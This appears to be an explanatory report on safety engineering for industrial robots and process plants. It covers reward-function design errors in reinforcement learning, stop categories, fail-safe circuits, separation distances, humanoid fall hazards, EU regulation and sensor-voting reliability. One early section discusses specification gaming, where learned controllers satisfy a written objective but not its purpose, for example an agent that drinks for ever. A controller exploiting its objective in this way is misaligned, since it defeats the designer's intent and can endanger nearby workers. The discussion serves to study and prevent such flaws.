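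Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have given 1 point whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. That reward matches the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added rewards or penalties for other things, such as being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues worked out the best behaviour under each submitted reward function, so that poor learning could not affect the result. The reward functions led to the right behaviour in 83 per cent of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

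One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. Each number is a reasonable grade for its condition, but the best policy under this reward function is to drink for ever. The agent can collect the 0.3 repeatedly by staying at the water, whereas if it sets out for food nine steps away, it has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on the way and being unable to eat. Most participants (83 per cent) graded conditions in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

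The choice of learning algorithm mattered too. Booth and colleagues studied the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layout. They retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), a reward function that the participant had dropped did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. In one case the dropped version scored 138,092 and the final one 1,031.

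This test is somewhat harsh, because with three algorithms and about four reward functions per person, a discarded function has many chances to beat the one the person chose. But a larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. When Booth and colleagues changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the ranking of 5,196 reward functions changed almost completely. A factory that updates its learning software but keeps its old cost function could therefore get quite different behaviour.

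The grid is a toy problem that involves no injuries, and many of the participants were students. But a robot cell has far more than four conditions to score, and its designer usually has no agreed measure of success to check the result against.

Industrial researchers also adjust penalties to help learning. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, a 2026 paper on factory robots, splits the collision penalty into one part for starting a collision and another for each moment of continued contact. The split may also describe harm better, since pinning someone does more damage than bumping into them, but the stated aim was to improve learning. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) says that engineers in chemical process control typically choose penalty settings by rule of thumb.

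### Kinds of specification error

Amodei, Olah and colleagues described several of these problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They pointed out that leaving something out of an objective "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. DeepMind (2020) uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the written objective but not its purpose, and attributes it to the specification rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

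An industrial cost function can be wrong in at least five ways, and increasing the penalty for injury fixes only one of them, a wrong weight. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), factory vehicles lose 0.01 points for each idle workstation at each step and 1 point for colliding with another vehicle. A collision is therefore penalized less than leaving ten workstations idle for more than ten steps. That weight may be reasonable for minor vehicle damage, but it would be far too low if a designer reused it for collisions with workers.

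The weights matter even more when two terms conflict. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) penalises a robot for being too close to its human partner and for being too far away while they work together. According to the paper, the penalty for being too far away will "compete with the safety cost".

If a hazard is missing from the cost function, no weight applies to it. The reward function for the palm-picking robot of Mulkana and colleagues has this kind of gap. It counts only the force perpendicular to the simulated hand, which is a flat plate. A real gripper could pinch a fold of skin while closing on a screw, and little in the reward function would discourage this.

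Designers often use a stand-in measure because they cannot measure harm directly. Abbas and colleagues penalised their arm for colliding at more than 250 millimetres per second, a limit from the robot-safety standard, and expected lower speeds to reduce the force of impact. In simulation, the average collision speed fell from 0.44 to 0.23 in the basic task and from 0.26 to 0.21 with an obstacle. On the real robot, the average collision force rose from 35 to 37 N in the basic task and from 24 to 32 N with the obstacle. Each real-world average is based on only about 20 tests, so the rise may be chance, but the expected fall did not appear. The team blames the simulator's physics. The contact-force formula also includes factors other than speed.

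Distance is another common stand-in for safety. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) counts a collision whenever a robot and a pedestrian come within a set distance. By that measure, passing just outside that distance at full speed is as safe as passing slowly.

A cost function can also list the right hazard but model only part of the space where it occurs. *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (Liu, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for a robot that clears blocks from a table together with a person. The planner divides the table into a 10-by-10 grid and represents the person as two arms, which stay at a fixed height in the experiment. The planner learns to avoid squares where the arms often are. If the person leans over to look for a dropped block, their head is in the robot's workspace but not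 in the planner's model. A higher collision penalty would make the robot keep farther from the arms without protecting the head.

Finally, even a correct cost function can apply the wrong penalty if the robot's sensors misidentify an object. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) sets a separate collision penalty for each type of object, so a designer can make the penalty for hitting a person higher than the one for hitting a carton. Suppose a warehouse robot used the penalties from the pedestrian study above, 0.5 for a person and 0.05 for an obstacle. If its camera system mistook a worker crouching behind a pallet for a carton, the penalty for hitting the worker would be ten times too small. A designer could avoid this by giving every unidentified object the penalty for a person, but the robot would then stop or detour unnecessarily more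 often.

### Treating the written cost as evidence

Because designers make mistakes, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, a designer has tested a robot on familiar types of ground. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, the reward function turns this into an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into it.

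The method considers many possible true objectives $w$ and asks how well each explains the written one, $\tilde w$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

The term $P(\tilde w \mid w)$ is high if the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produced in the designer's test environments also scores well under $w$. Suppose an engineer tests a warehouse robot among racks and cartons, with nobody present. One possible objective sets the cost of hitting a person at 100, and another sets it at 10 million. The written cost function is equally likely under both, because no test involved a person. The robot therefore remains uncertain about that cost, and if it plans for the worst plausible objective, it keeps away from people.

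Booth and colleagues found that the reward functions their participants wrote were fairly reliable in easy layouts and unreliable in hard ones. This supports the idea that a written reward function is better evidence about the situations its designer had in mind than about others.

The safety in the warehouse example, however, comes from assuming that hitting a person might be very costly and planning for the worst, not from the written cost function. Someone still has to choose the range of possible objectives, and if it includes only racks, cartons and distance, the robot will not plan for the possibility that hitting a person is costly.

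### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

A controller can also learn constraints by watching skilled operators. If the known cost function favours a short path but the operators always take a longer one, the most likely explanation is that something rules out the short path. This method can discover rules that operators follow but have never written down. It can also mistake a habit for a rule, and it learns nothing about dangerous actions that operators had no reason to consider.

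*SHaRe-RL* (2025) uses human guidance to train a robot for industrial assembly. An operator first records demonstrations by remote control and can then press a button to take over during training. The operator can also cause rare failures on purpose, such as a jammed part, so that the robot learns to recover from them. This method can't be used for failures that injure people, such as a crushed hand. A separate layer limits the forces that the robot applies.

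Another approach is to ask people to compare outcomes. Suppose a designer knows only that $W$, the weight on an injury, is between £10,000 and £10 million. If a manager would scrap the £2,000 part to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, that choice implies that $W$ is above £2 million. If each question splits the remaining range at its geometric mean, five consistent answers narrow $W$ to a range whose upper end is about 1.24 times its lower end.

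Real answers are less consistent. Managers comparing chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 may show the same scope insensitivity as survey respondents. Methods that learn from comparisons usually allow for inconsistency by assuming that the chance of preferring outcome A to outcome B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rewards to be learned. This creates a different problem if the answers are perfectly consistent. When people always choose an outcome without an injury over one with an injury, whatever the saving, a larger penalty always fits the answers slightly better. The data then set no upper limit on it, and the learned penalty depends on when the training stops or on other technical settings. The people expressed a strict priority, but the controller receives an arbitrary price.

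Comparisons also cannot reveal a hazard that nobody included in them. Knox and colleagues note that methods for learning rewards have traditionally fitted only the weights, leaving the designer to choose what to measure. Neural networks may avoid this because they can learn from less processed data. But there is no obvious way to check the learned reward without already knowing the true objective, and Knox and colleagues consider blind trust in it unacceptable where safety is at stake. They recommend applying tests such as the crash-rate calculation to learned rewards as well.

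### Rare injuries and unfamiliar situations

All of these methods need examples, and serious injuries are rare. Suppose a robot cell would injure someone once in 10 million cycles on average. A record of 1 million cycles would then have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no injuries. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million, an engineer would need about 30 million cycles without an injury. At one cycle every ten seconds, day and night, that would take nine and a half years, during which nobody could change the cell or its software.

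Researchers use artificial examples to make up for the lack of real collision data. In the 2025 warehouse study, they placed imaginary obstacles on the recorded paths of real robots and used the results to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe movement. This method produces many examples of collisions without hurting anyone. But the examples include only collisions the researchers thought of, and they show where contact would occur without showing how badly it would injure someone.

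The remaining option is to have the controller act cautiously in situations unlike its training. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) compares a robot's surroundings with a continuously updated computer model and resumes training with new human demonstrations when the surroundings change. According to the paper, two earlier systems for working around people had no way to do this. Their designers trained them beforehand and assumed, in effect, that the workplace would stay the same.

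Caution depends on detecting that something is unfamiliar. A classifier that labels a crouching worker as a carton with 99 per cent confidence gives no warning. A more sensitive detector would react more often to new packaging, a changed floor marking or sunlight on a wet surface, and each reaction could waste a part or stop production for an hour. The designer therefore has to choose another threshold, this time for unfamiliarity, with even less data to base it on. The controller also needs a safe state that it can reach once it detects a problem.

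## Design rules for stopping factory machines

Most machine builders fit a safeguard, such as a laser scanner or a gate switch, that stops the machine whenever the safeguard trips, and never write a cost for injury into the controller. The machine stops whether its arm is holding a £2,000 part or nothing. But someone still has to decide how the machine stops and how close a person may come before it does, and production losses matter in both decisions.

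### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories. *How machines stop in emergency situations* (Control Design, 2024) explains them with examples from industry.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Fire |
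| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then power goes off | Conveyor, machine tool, printing press |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and power stays on | Robot waiting for a person to leave |

A category 1 stop can bring a machine to rest sooner than a category 0 stop, even though category 0 cuts the power immediately. If the surface of a heavy roll is moving at 10 metres per second and friction alone slows it by 0.5 metres per second each second, the roll keeps turning for 20 seconds after the power goes off. If the motor brakes it ten times as hard, it stops in 2 seconds. The category 1 stop is therefore much better for someone whose sleeve is caught in the roll.

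A category 1 stop relies on the motor and its electronics to do the braking, and they may be what has failed. Builders therefore often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the machine is still moving. The online guide *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety* recommends category 0 for emergency stops when a controller fault makes controlled braking unreliable.

A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a separate safety function has to check that the machine stays still and cut the power if it moves. But the arm keeps its position and grip, and can resume as soon as the person has left. The example of the £2,000 part assumed that stopping partway ruins it. For some tasks, a category 2 stop would only cause a delay of a few seconds instead, which makes the choice between the part and the person much easier. It would not help with a weld or a bead of glue that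 has to be laid in one pass.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while a safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically. ISO 13850 sets the rules for emergency stops. Its 2006 edition, since replaced, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts and that averts or reduces hazards to people, damage to machinery or damage to "work in progress". So an emergency stop may protect property too, even though ISO's risk-assessment standard leaves property out.

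Under the same edition, an emergency stop must override every other function in every operating mode. It must use category 0 or 1, because a machine with powered motors could still move. The machine must stay stopped until someone resets it by hand. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one.

ISO also forbids builders from using an emergency stop as a substitute for safeguards. Someone has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button. If that takes 1.5 seconds, an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 2.25 metres. The arm may also have pinned the person closest to the button.

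A protective stop can use any of the three stop categories. Where the risk assessment allows it, the machine can restart by itself once the area is clear. This reduces production delays, because an arm that stops 50 times a shift for passing workers would otherwise need someone to walk over and reset it each time.

### Circuits that fail towards a stop

Builders design machines to need a continuous signal to run, so that a broken wire doesn't disable the stop function unnoticed. Current flows constantly through the contacts of the emergency-stop button, and pressing the button interrupts it. A cut cable, a loose terminal or a dead power supply also interrupts the current, so each of these faults stops the machine. If pressing the button sent a current instead, a cut cable would go unnoticed until someone tried to stop the machine.

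The button's contacts could also weld together, so ISO requires a direct opening action, in which the force of the hand pushes them apart, and a latch that keeps them apart.

The same principle applies to other parts of a machine:

- A spring closes a robot's brake, and electricity holds it open.
- A spring closes a fuel valve when its control signal fails, but opens a cooling-water valve.
- Many industrial sensors send 4 milliamps for their lowest reading and 20 for their highest, so a current of zero indicates a broken wire and not an empty tank.
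- On a safety network, a controller expects a fresh message every few milliseconds and stops the machine if none arrives.

These rules increase the number of needless stops. A loose connector will halt a line even when nobody is in danger, and a duplicate circuit adds another connector that can come loose. Builders generally accept needless stops because a missed stop could kill someone, although frequent stops also tempt workers to disable the safeguard. How many needless stops to accept for a given reduction in missed ones depends on probabilities, which the next section covers.

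These circuits detect a missing signal much better than a wrong one. A pressure sensor that reads too low, like the faulty one in the simulated acetone plant, still sends a current in its normal range, so the circuit does not register a fault. Detecting the error requires a second sensor, preferably of a different type so that the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

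A machine with an axis that moves up and down can be dangerous even with its power off, although fail-safe circuits are designed on the assumption that cutting power makes a machine safe. When the motor loses power, a heavy load starts to fall, and the brake needs a moment to close. In free fall, the load drops 5 cm and reaches 1 metre per second after 0.1 seconds, and drops 20 cm and reaches 2 metres per second after 0.2 seconds. Gearing and friction usually reduce these figures, but the load could still crush a hand underneath. In a category 1 stop, the motor can hold the load until the brake has closed.

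Grippers have a similar problem. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by an IEEE study group, cites ISO guidance that a robot should not drop its load when it loses power. An electromagnet would drop the load, while a gripper held closed by a spring would keep hold of it. But the spring would also hold a trapped finger, so workers need a way to open the gripper without power. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not impair any means of releasing trapped people.

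In a cold rolling mill, metal strip runs between heavy rolls under high tension. An article in Control Design by an engineer at the metals company Arconic explains that an abrupt loss of power would leave the strip under tension. The strip could then break and damage the mill, and a broken end can whip across the floor. A category 1 stop reduces the tension gradually before the power goes off, which the article says "saves the material and the people".

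The same stop is better for both the strip and the crew, so the mill's operators don't have to choose between them. A designer who started by setting a weight for injury and a price for steel might never notice this. Such a stop is worth looking for before anyone argues about weights, although many machines won't have one.

Chemical reactions can also continue after the power goes off. If a reaction gives off heat, cutting all power stops the stirrer and the cooling pump, and the temperature may rise out of control. The safe response is usually to stop the feed but keep cooling and stirring, on backup power if necessary. The simulated acetone reactor needs nearly the opposite treatment because its feed helps to cool it, so no general rule such as "close every valve" would be safe for both reactors.

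A controlled stop takes time. If a mill takes 10 seconds to run down, it is still dangerous for those 10 seconds, so a gate that only triggers the stop is not enough. Builders use a lock that keeps the gate shut until the rolls are still. The lock protects people outside the gate but not anyone already inside, so the risk assessment used to set the stopping time has to cover both.

### Approved exits for each step of an action

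The right way to stop can also change from one second to the next. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that a robot's physical actions are not all-or-nothing, and that halting one midway can create risks of its own. Engineers should therefore approve in advance an exit state that specifies how an autonomous robot ends an action it is no longer allowed to continue.

For the arm with the £2,000 part, a list of exits might look like this:

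| Step | If the arm simply freezes | Possible approved exit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving empty towards the part | Little happens | Stop and wait |
| Closing the gripper | Part half held, and may slip | Open the gripper and back away |
| Carrying the part | Load hangs in the air | Set it down at the nearest marked place |
| Pressing the part into a housing | Part jammed under force | Release the force and hold position |

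Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes a robot that has lost its authorisation from one that has a fault or faces a hazard. A supervisor might cancel an order while the arm is safely carrying a part. The arm should stop working on the order, but nobody is in danger, so it has time to put the part down. If a person walks into the cell during the same movement, the arm may have to stop at once with the part in its grip. An exit list therefore needs separate entries for the two cases, because otherwise saving a part could delay a protective stop.

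Some factories already have a partial list of suitable exits. PackML (a standard set of operating states for packaging machines), ISA-88 (a standard for batch production) and the fail positions of valves may all define some. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking which exits these sources cover, then withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. Engineers should also record who approved each exit and how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

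Testing stops at random times is a sensible way to find gaps between steps, but it takes many trials. Suppose a 20-second cycle includes 0.2 seconds for which nobody has defined an exit. Each trial has a 1 per cent chance of landing in that gap, so engineers need about 300 trials for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Learned controllers are harder to cover because an arm trained on demonstrations may have no distinct steps to which an engineer could attach an exit, and it may pass through positions that nobody listed.

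### Speed and separation monitoring

A stop only protects someone if it finishes before they reach the hazard. Speed and separation monitoring therefore stops the robot when the nearest person comes within a protective distance. The method in ISO/TS 15066 adds up everything that can close the gap before the arm is still. With its two allowances for measurement error combined as $Z$, the formula is

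$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z$$

- $v_h$ is the speed at which the person approaches, normally taken as 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.
- $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, and $T_s$ is the time the arm then takes to stop.
- $v_r$ is the arm's speed towards the person, so $v_r T_r$ is how far it moves before braking starts.
- $B$ is the distance it covers while braking.
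- $C$ is how far part of a body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects the person. A scanner near the floor detects legs, for example, while a hand may already be stretched out ahead of them.
- $Z$ covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Take an arm that moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily to a halt in another 0.4 seconds, covering 0.3 metres. Let $C$ be 0.85 metres, about an arm's length, and $Z$ 0.10 metres. Then

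$$S = 1.6 \times 0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.85 + 0.10 = 2.20 \text{ metres}$$

A slower arm needs less time and less room to stop. With the same brakes and sensors, the distance shrinks as follows:

| Arm's speed | Person's movement | Arm's movement | $C + Z$ | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.45 m | 0.95 m | 2.20 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.15 m | 0.95 m | 1.58 m |
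| 0.25 m/s | 0.27 m | 0.03 m | 0.95 m | 1.25 m |

Slowing down instead of stopping saves production. If a worker stands 1.9 metres away to load a rack, an arm that can only run at full speed or stop produces nothing until they leave. An arm that adjusts its speed can run at about 1.16 metres per second, more than three-quarters of full speed, and still satisfy the formula. If the worker walks closer, the arm slows further, and it stops if they come within the distance for its lowest speed. The arm has to begin slowing a little early because slowing takes time. To settle at 0.25 metres per second in front of someone who keeps walking towards it, this arm would have to start braking at about 2.4 metres.

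The formula does not include the value of the part. An optimising controller can still look for the most profitable movement within the limit, perhaps by working on the far side of the table while someone is near.

The formula includes judgements about people. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres in the half-second before the arm stops, instead of the 0.8 metres assumed for someone walking. The allowance for an outstretched hand would cover the extra 0.7 metres if the runner's arms were at their sides, but not if they were reaching forward. Designing for runners would require a larger distance and cause more stops for everyone else. Whoever chose a walking pace accepted some risk in exchange for output, even though the formula includes no price for injury.

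Under the same formula, a slower exit requires a larger protective distance. If the arm needs two extra seconds to set its load down before it stops, a walking person covers another 3.2 metres in that time, so the distance rises from 2.2 to at least 5.4 metres. Few factories have that much room around every robot, so exits that involve further movement are more practical when nobody is approaching.

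### Robots that fall when their power is cut

An ordinary robot arm stays where it is when its brakes are on and its power is off. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid robot, which balances on two legs, is not necessarily safe in the same condition, because its locked pose may be unbalanced. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop could cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it.

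Such a fall could do serious harm. According to the study group, current humanoids average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight. If one toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. If its centre of mass dropped 0.7 metres, the fall would release about 450 joules. In the drop tests mentioned earlier, skulls did not usually fracture below 50 joules. Only part of the robot's energy would go into a person it hit, and its knees might buckle and soften the fall, but the total is about nine times that level, so these effects may not prevent serious injury.

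Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how a fail-safe circuit worked as intended but created a new hazard on Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid. An early version used an external safety controller, and the robot fell whenever it lost communication with that controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so Digit now comes to a controlled halt before losing power, even when communication fails.

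Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists the same stop among the robot's new safety features. Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, can move out of the way, stop or sit down when it detects someone, Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Sitting is a better safe state than standing still because it lowers the robot's centre of gravity and widens its base. But the robot needs power to sit down, and a failure on the way down could tip it over.

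Prather and Keller conclude that engineers cannot eliminate the hazard of an actively balancing robot falling. They can only reduce the risk and judge whether what remains is acceptable. Balancing also becomes part of the safety system, and it is hard to certify because engineers normally rate a safety function by how often its components fail per hour. A humanoid can fall with every component working if someone pushes it or the floor is wet. The study group therefore wants tests of how often the robot succeeds at particular tasks, such as keeping its balance when pushed. It says that no published standard yet contains such tests.

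The study group gives an example of how separation monitoring could work, but does not propose it as a rule. The robot would plant both feet when someone approached. The protected zone would extend at least as far as the robot could fall, a distance equal to its height, and the zone's shape would depend on how the robot was moving. If a humanoid of average height walks at 0.5 metres per second and needs 1 second to plant its feet, the protective distance is about 3.0 metres, using the reaction time and sensor allowances above. Adding the fall zone increases it to 4.6 metres. The fixed arm at the same speed needs 1.4 metres. A humanoid that had to keep everyone 4.6 metres away would lose much of the advantage of being able to work in spaces built for people.

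Allowing a humanoid robot to touch people is also difficult, because the contact limits for collaborative robots assume an arm on a stable base. The study group considers the right limits for a humanoid completely unknown.

Existing safety standards do not fully cover robots that balance actively. The British standards body BSI explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, while the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around. The American standard for mobile robots, R15.08-1, does not exclude legged robots, but Prather and Keller note that its stability rules cover only loads heavy enough to tip the robot over.

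A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. It covers legged or wheeled industrial robots that could become unstable without power, in workplaces closed to the public. ISO lists it as a committee draft, and a second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. Novanta, whose staff take part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a European version of the project, which started in January 2026.

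China has moved faster, though on a broader subject. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and mostly concern performance, such as how reliably a robot grasps objects. They also recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报, 2026). A speed limit reduces the force of a walking collision, but it doesn't soften the fall of a robot that topples from standing still.

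### European law from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. Its rules on stopping follow the same logic as the stop categories. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its motors. If the power has to stay on for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill. Losing a network connection must also not create a dangerous situation, which would rule out a robot that falls over whenever its safety controller loses its connection.

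Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. If a machine with self-evolving behaviour can operate with some autonomy, it must also stay within its defined task and movement space. Its software must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

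These rules give builders a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety layer. Suppose a learned controller plans the arm's movements, while a conventional scanner stops the arm when someone comes too close. The scanner performs the safety function, so the learned controller does not by itself trigger the independent assessment. Replacing the scanner with a neural network that keeps learning would trigger it. The wording is less clear about a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, since its behaviour no longer evolves after delivery.

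The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under laws such as the machinery rules. From August 2027, such AI was due to have to meet additional requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the political agreement of May 2026 that led to the amendment, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission is to add corresponding health and safety requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Builders should therefore have one set of rules to follow, but they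 will not know its full content until the Commission has written those requirements.

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) points out that the changes to the AI Act did not delay the Machinery Regulation. It also reports that a guide reviewed five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. Manufacturers normally show that they comply with the law by following a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised for the purpose. From January 2027 until such a standard exists for walking robots, the maker of a factory humanoid will have to show through its own analysis and tests that the robot can stop without falling on someone.

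## Reliability calculations for missed and needless shutdowns

A sensor that can shut down a machine or plant can fail by missing a real danger or by forcing a stop when there is none. Engineers calculate the probability of a miss and the yearly rate of needless stops. The acceptable probability of a miss depends on how badly people could be hurt, while the company largely decides how many needless stops to accept.

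### The risk graph for machines

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets the required reliability with a risk graph, which is a small decision tree. As the switch maker IDEC explains, the engineer starts by assuming that the safety function has already failed, for example that opening a gate no longer stops the machine behind it. The engineer then rates the likely injury, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Certifico reproduces the graph, which amounts to this table:

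| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare or brief exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare or brief exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

A slight injury normally heals, and a serious one normally doesn't. The letters are performance levels, and each has a ceiling on dangerous failures per hour:

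| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Equivalent in continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | One in 1.1 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | One in 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1 million | One in 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1 million | One in 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million | One in 1,140 years |

The heavy arm would kill half the people within its reach. If workers enter its cell several times an hour and could not dodge it, the graph gives level e. The graph has no branch for the value of the £2,000 part, so the level would be the same if the part were worth £2 million. According to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, this level is a minimum. Under the 2023 edition of the standard, the designer must record it for each safety function, along with the event that triggers the function and the reaction that leads to the safe state (DGUV, *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*,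 2023).

The graph is crude, because a permanently stiff finger and three deaths both count as serious. IEC 62061, an alternative standard, uses finer scores. In an example from Pilz's *Standards Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, a hazard scores 4 for exposure, 3 for the probability of the hazardous event and 5 for the difficulty of avoiding it. The engineer adds these to get 12 and looks up the total against the severity score. This scheme has no score for lost production either.

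Neither method determines how sensitive the safeguard should be. A level e scanner will very reliably stop the arm when something enters its zone, but somebody still has to choose the zone and therefore how many needless stops to accept.

### Integrity levels and separate ratings in process plants

A process plant may go years without needing its emergency shutdown, so engineers there usually work with the probability that the shutdown fails when the plant needs it. They call each such need a demand. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, groups the permitted probabilities into safety integrity levels. A level 1 shutdown function may miss up to 1 demand in 10, level 2 up to 1 in 100, level 3 up to 1 in 1,000 and level 4 up to 1 in 10,000.

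This system covers damage to property, which the machine standards dropped. IEC 61508, the parent standard, defines harm to include damage to "property or the environment". Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international report on AI in safety systems, reprints the definition. Many companies therefore rate each hazard separately for people, the environment and assets, and apply the strictest rating.

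Suppose a reactor would burst through overpressure about once in ten years if nothing shut it down, and the company has these limits:

| Consequence | Tolerated frequency | Permitted chance of missing a demand | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | Once in 5,000 years | 0.002 | 2 |
| Serious pollution | Once in 500 years | 0.02 | 1 |
| $5 million of damage | Once in 200 years | 0.05 | 1 |

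For each rating, the permitted chance that the shutdown fails when needed is the tolerated frequency of harm divided by the frequency of demands. The shutdown has to meet the figure for people, 0.002. For a controller, each rating is a constraint, so an expensive reactor can tighten the requirement but never loosen it.

A weakness of the rule is that it gives a hazard close to the limit in all three rows the same protection as one that only threatens people. It also still puts an implicit price on a death, through the column of tolerated frequencies. The company tolerates $5 million of damage every 200 years, an average of $25,000 a year. If it considers the average loss in each row equally bad, one death in 5,000 years also counts as $25,000 a year, which prices a death at $125 million. That is almost nine times the American official value, but a different table could easily imply a price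 below it.

### One sensor, two sensors or three

Suppose each pressure sensor on the reactor has 0.02 dangerous failures a year, in which it sticks at a normal reading and nobody notices until the annual test. It also has 0.1 safe failures a year, in which it wrongly reports high pressure, and a technician repairs these in eight hours. In the standards, a "safe" failure is one that pushes the plant towards a shutdown.

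With one sensor, the chance that it has stuck by time $t$ after a test is about $\lambda_D t$, where $\lambda_D$ is the dangerous failure rate. Averaged over a test interval $T$, this is

$$\frac{\lambda_D T}{2} = \frac{0.02 \times 1}{2} = 0.01$$

The shutdown function fails to act on 1 demand in 100. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this number is also the average fraction of time the function is unavailable, which here is about 88 hours a year. Needless shutdowns occur at the safe failure rate, which is once in ten years.

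In one-out-of-two voting, the plant has two sensors and either can trip it. It misses a demand only if both are stuck. The probability of that at time $t$ is about $(\lambda_D t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda_D T)^2/3$ over the year, or about 0.00013. But a false alarm from either sensor stops the plant, so needless trips double to 0.2 a year.

In two-out-of-three voting, at least two of three sensors have to report high pressure. Any of three pairs can fail together, so the chance of a miss is three times as high as with one-out-of-two, at $(\lambda_D T)^2$ or 0.0004. For a needless trip, one of the three sensors must fail safe, at a rate of $3\lambda_S$, and one of the remaining two must do the same before the repair is finished. With a repair time $R$ of eight hours, or 0.00091 years, the rate is

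$$3\lambda_S \times 2\lambda_S R = 6 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.00091 \approx 0.000055 \text{ a year}$$

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives a general rule behind these results. If a shutdown requires $M$ of $N$ sensors to signal, then $N-M+1$ of them must not signal if a needless trip is to be avoided. Ye's example is a pipeline with two shutdown valves in series. Closing either valve stops the flow in an emergency, but both must stay open to keep it going during normal operation.

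| Voting | Chance of missing a demand | Needless trips a year | One needless trip in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.000055 | 18,000 years |

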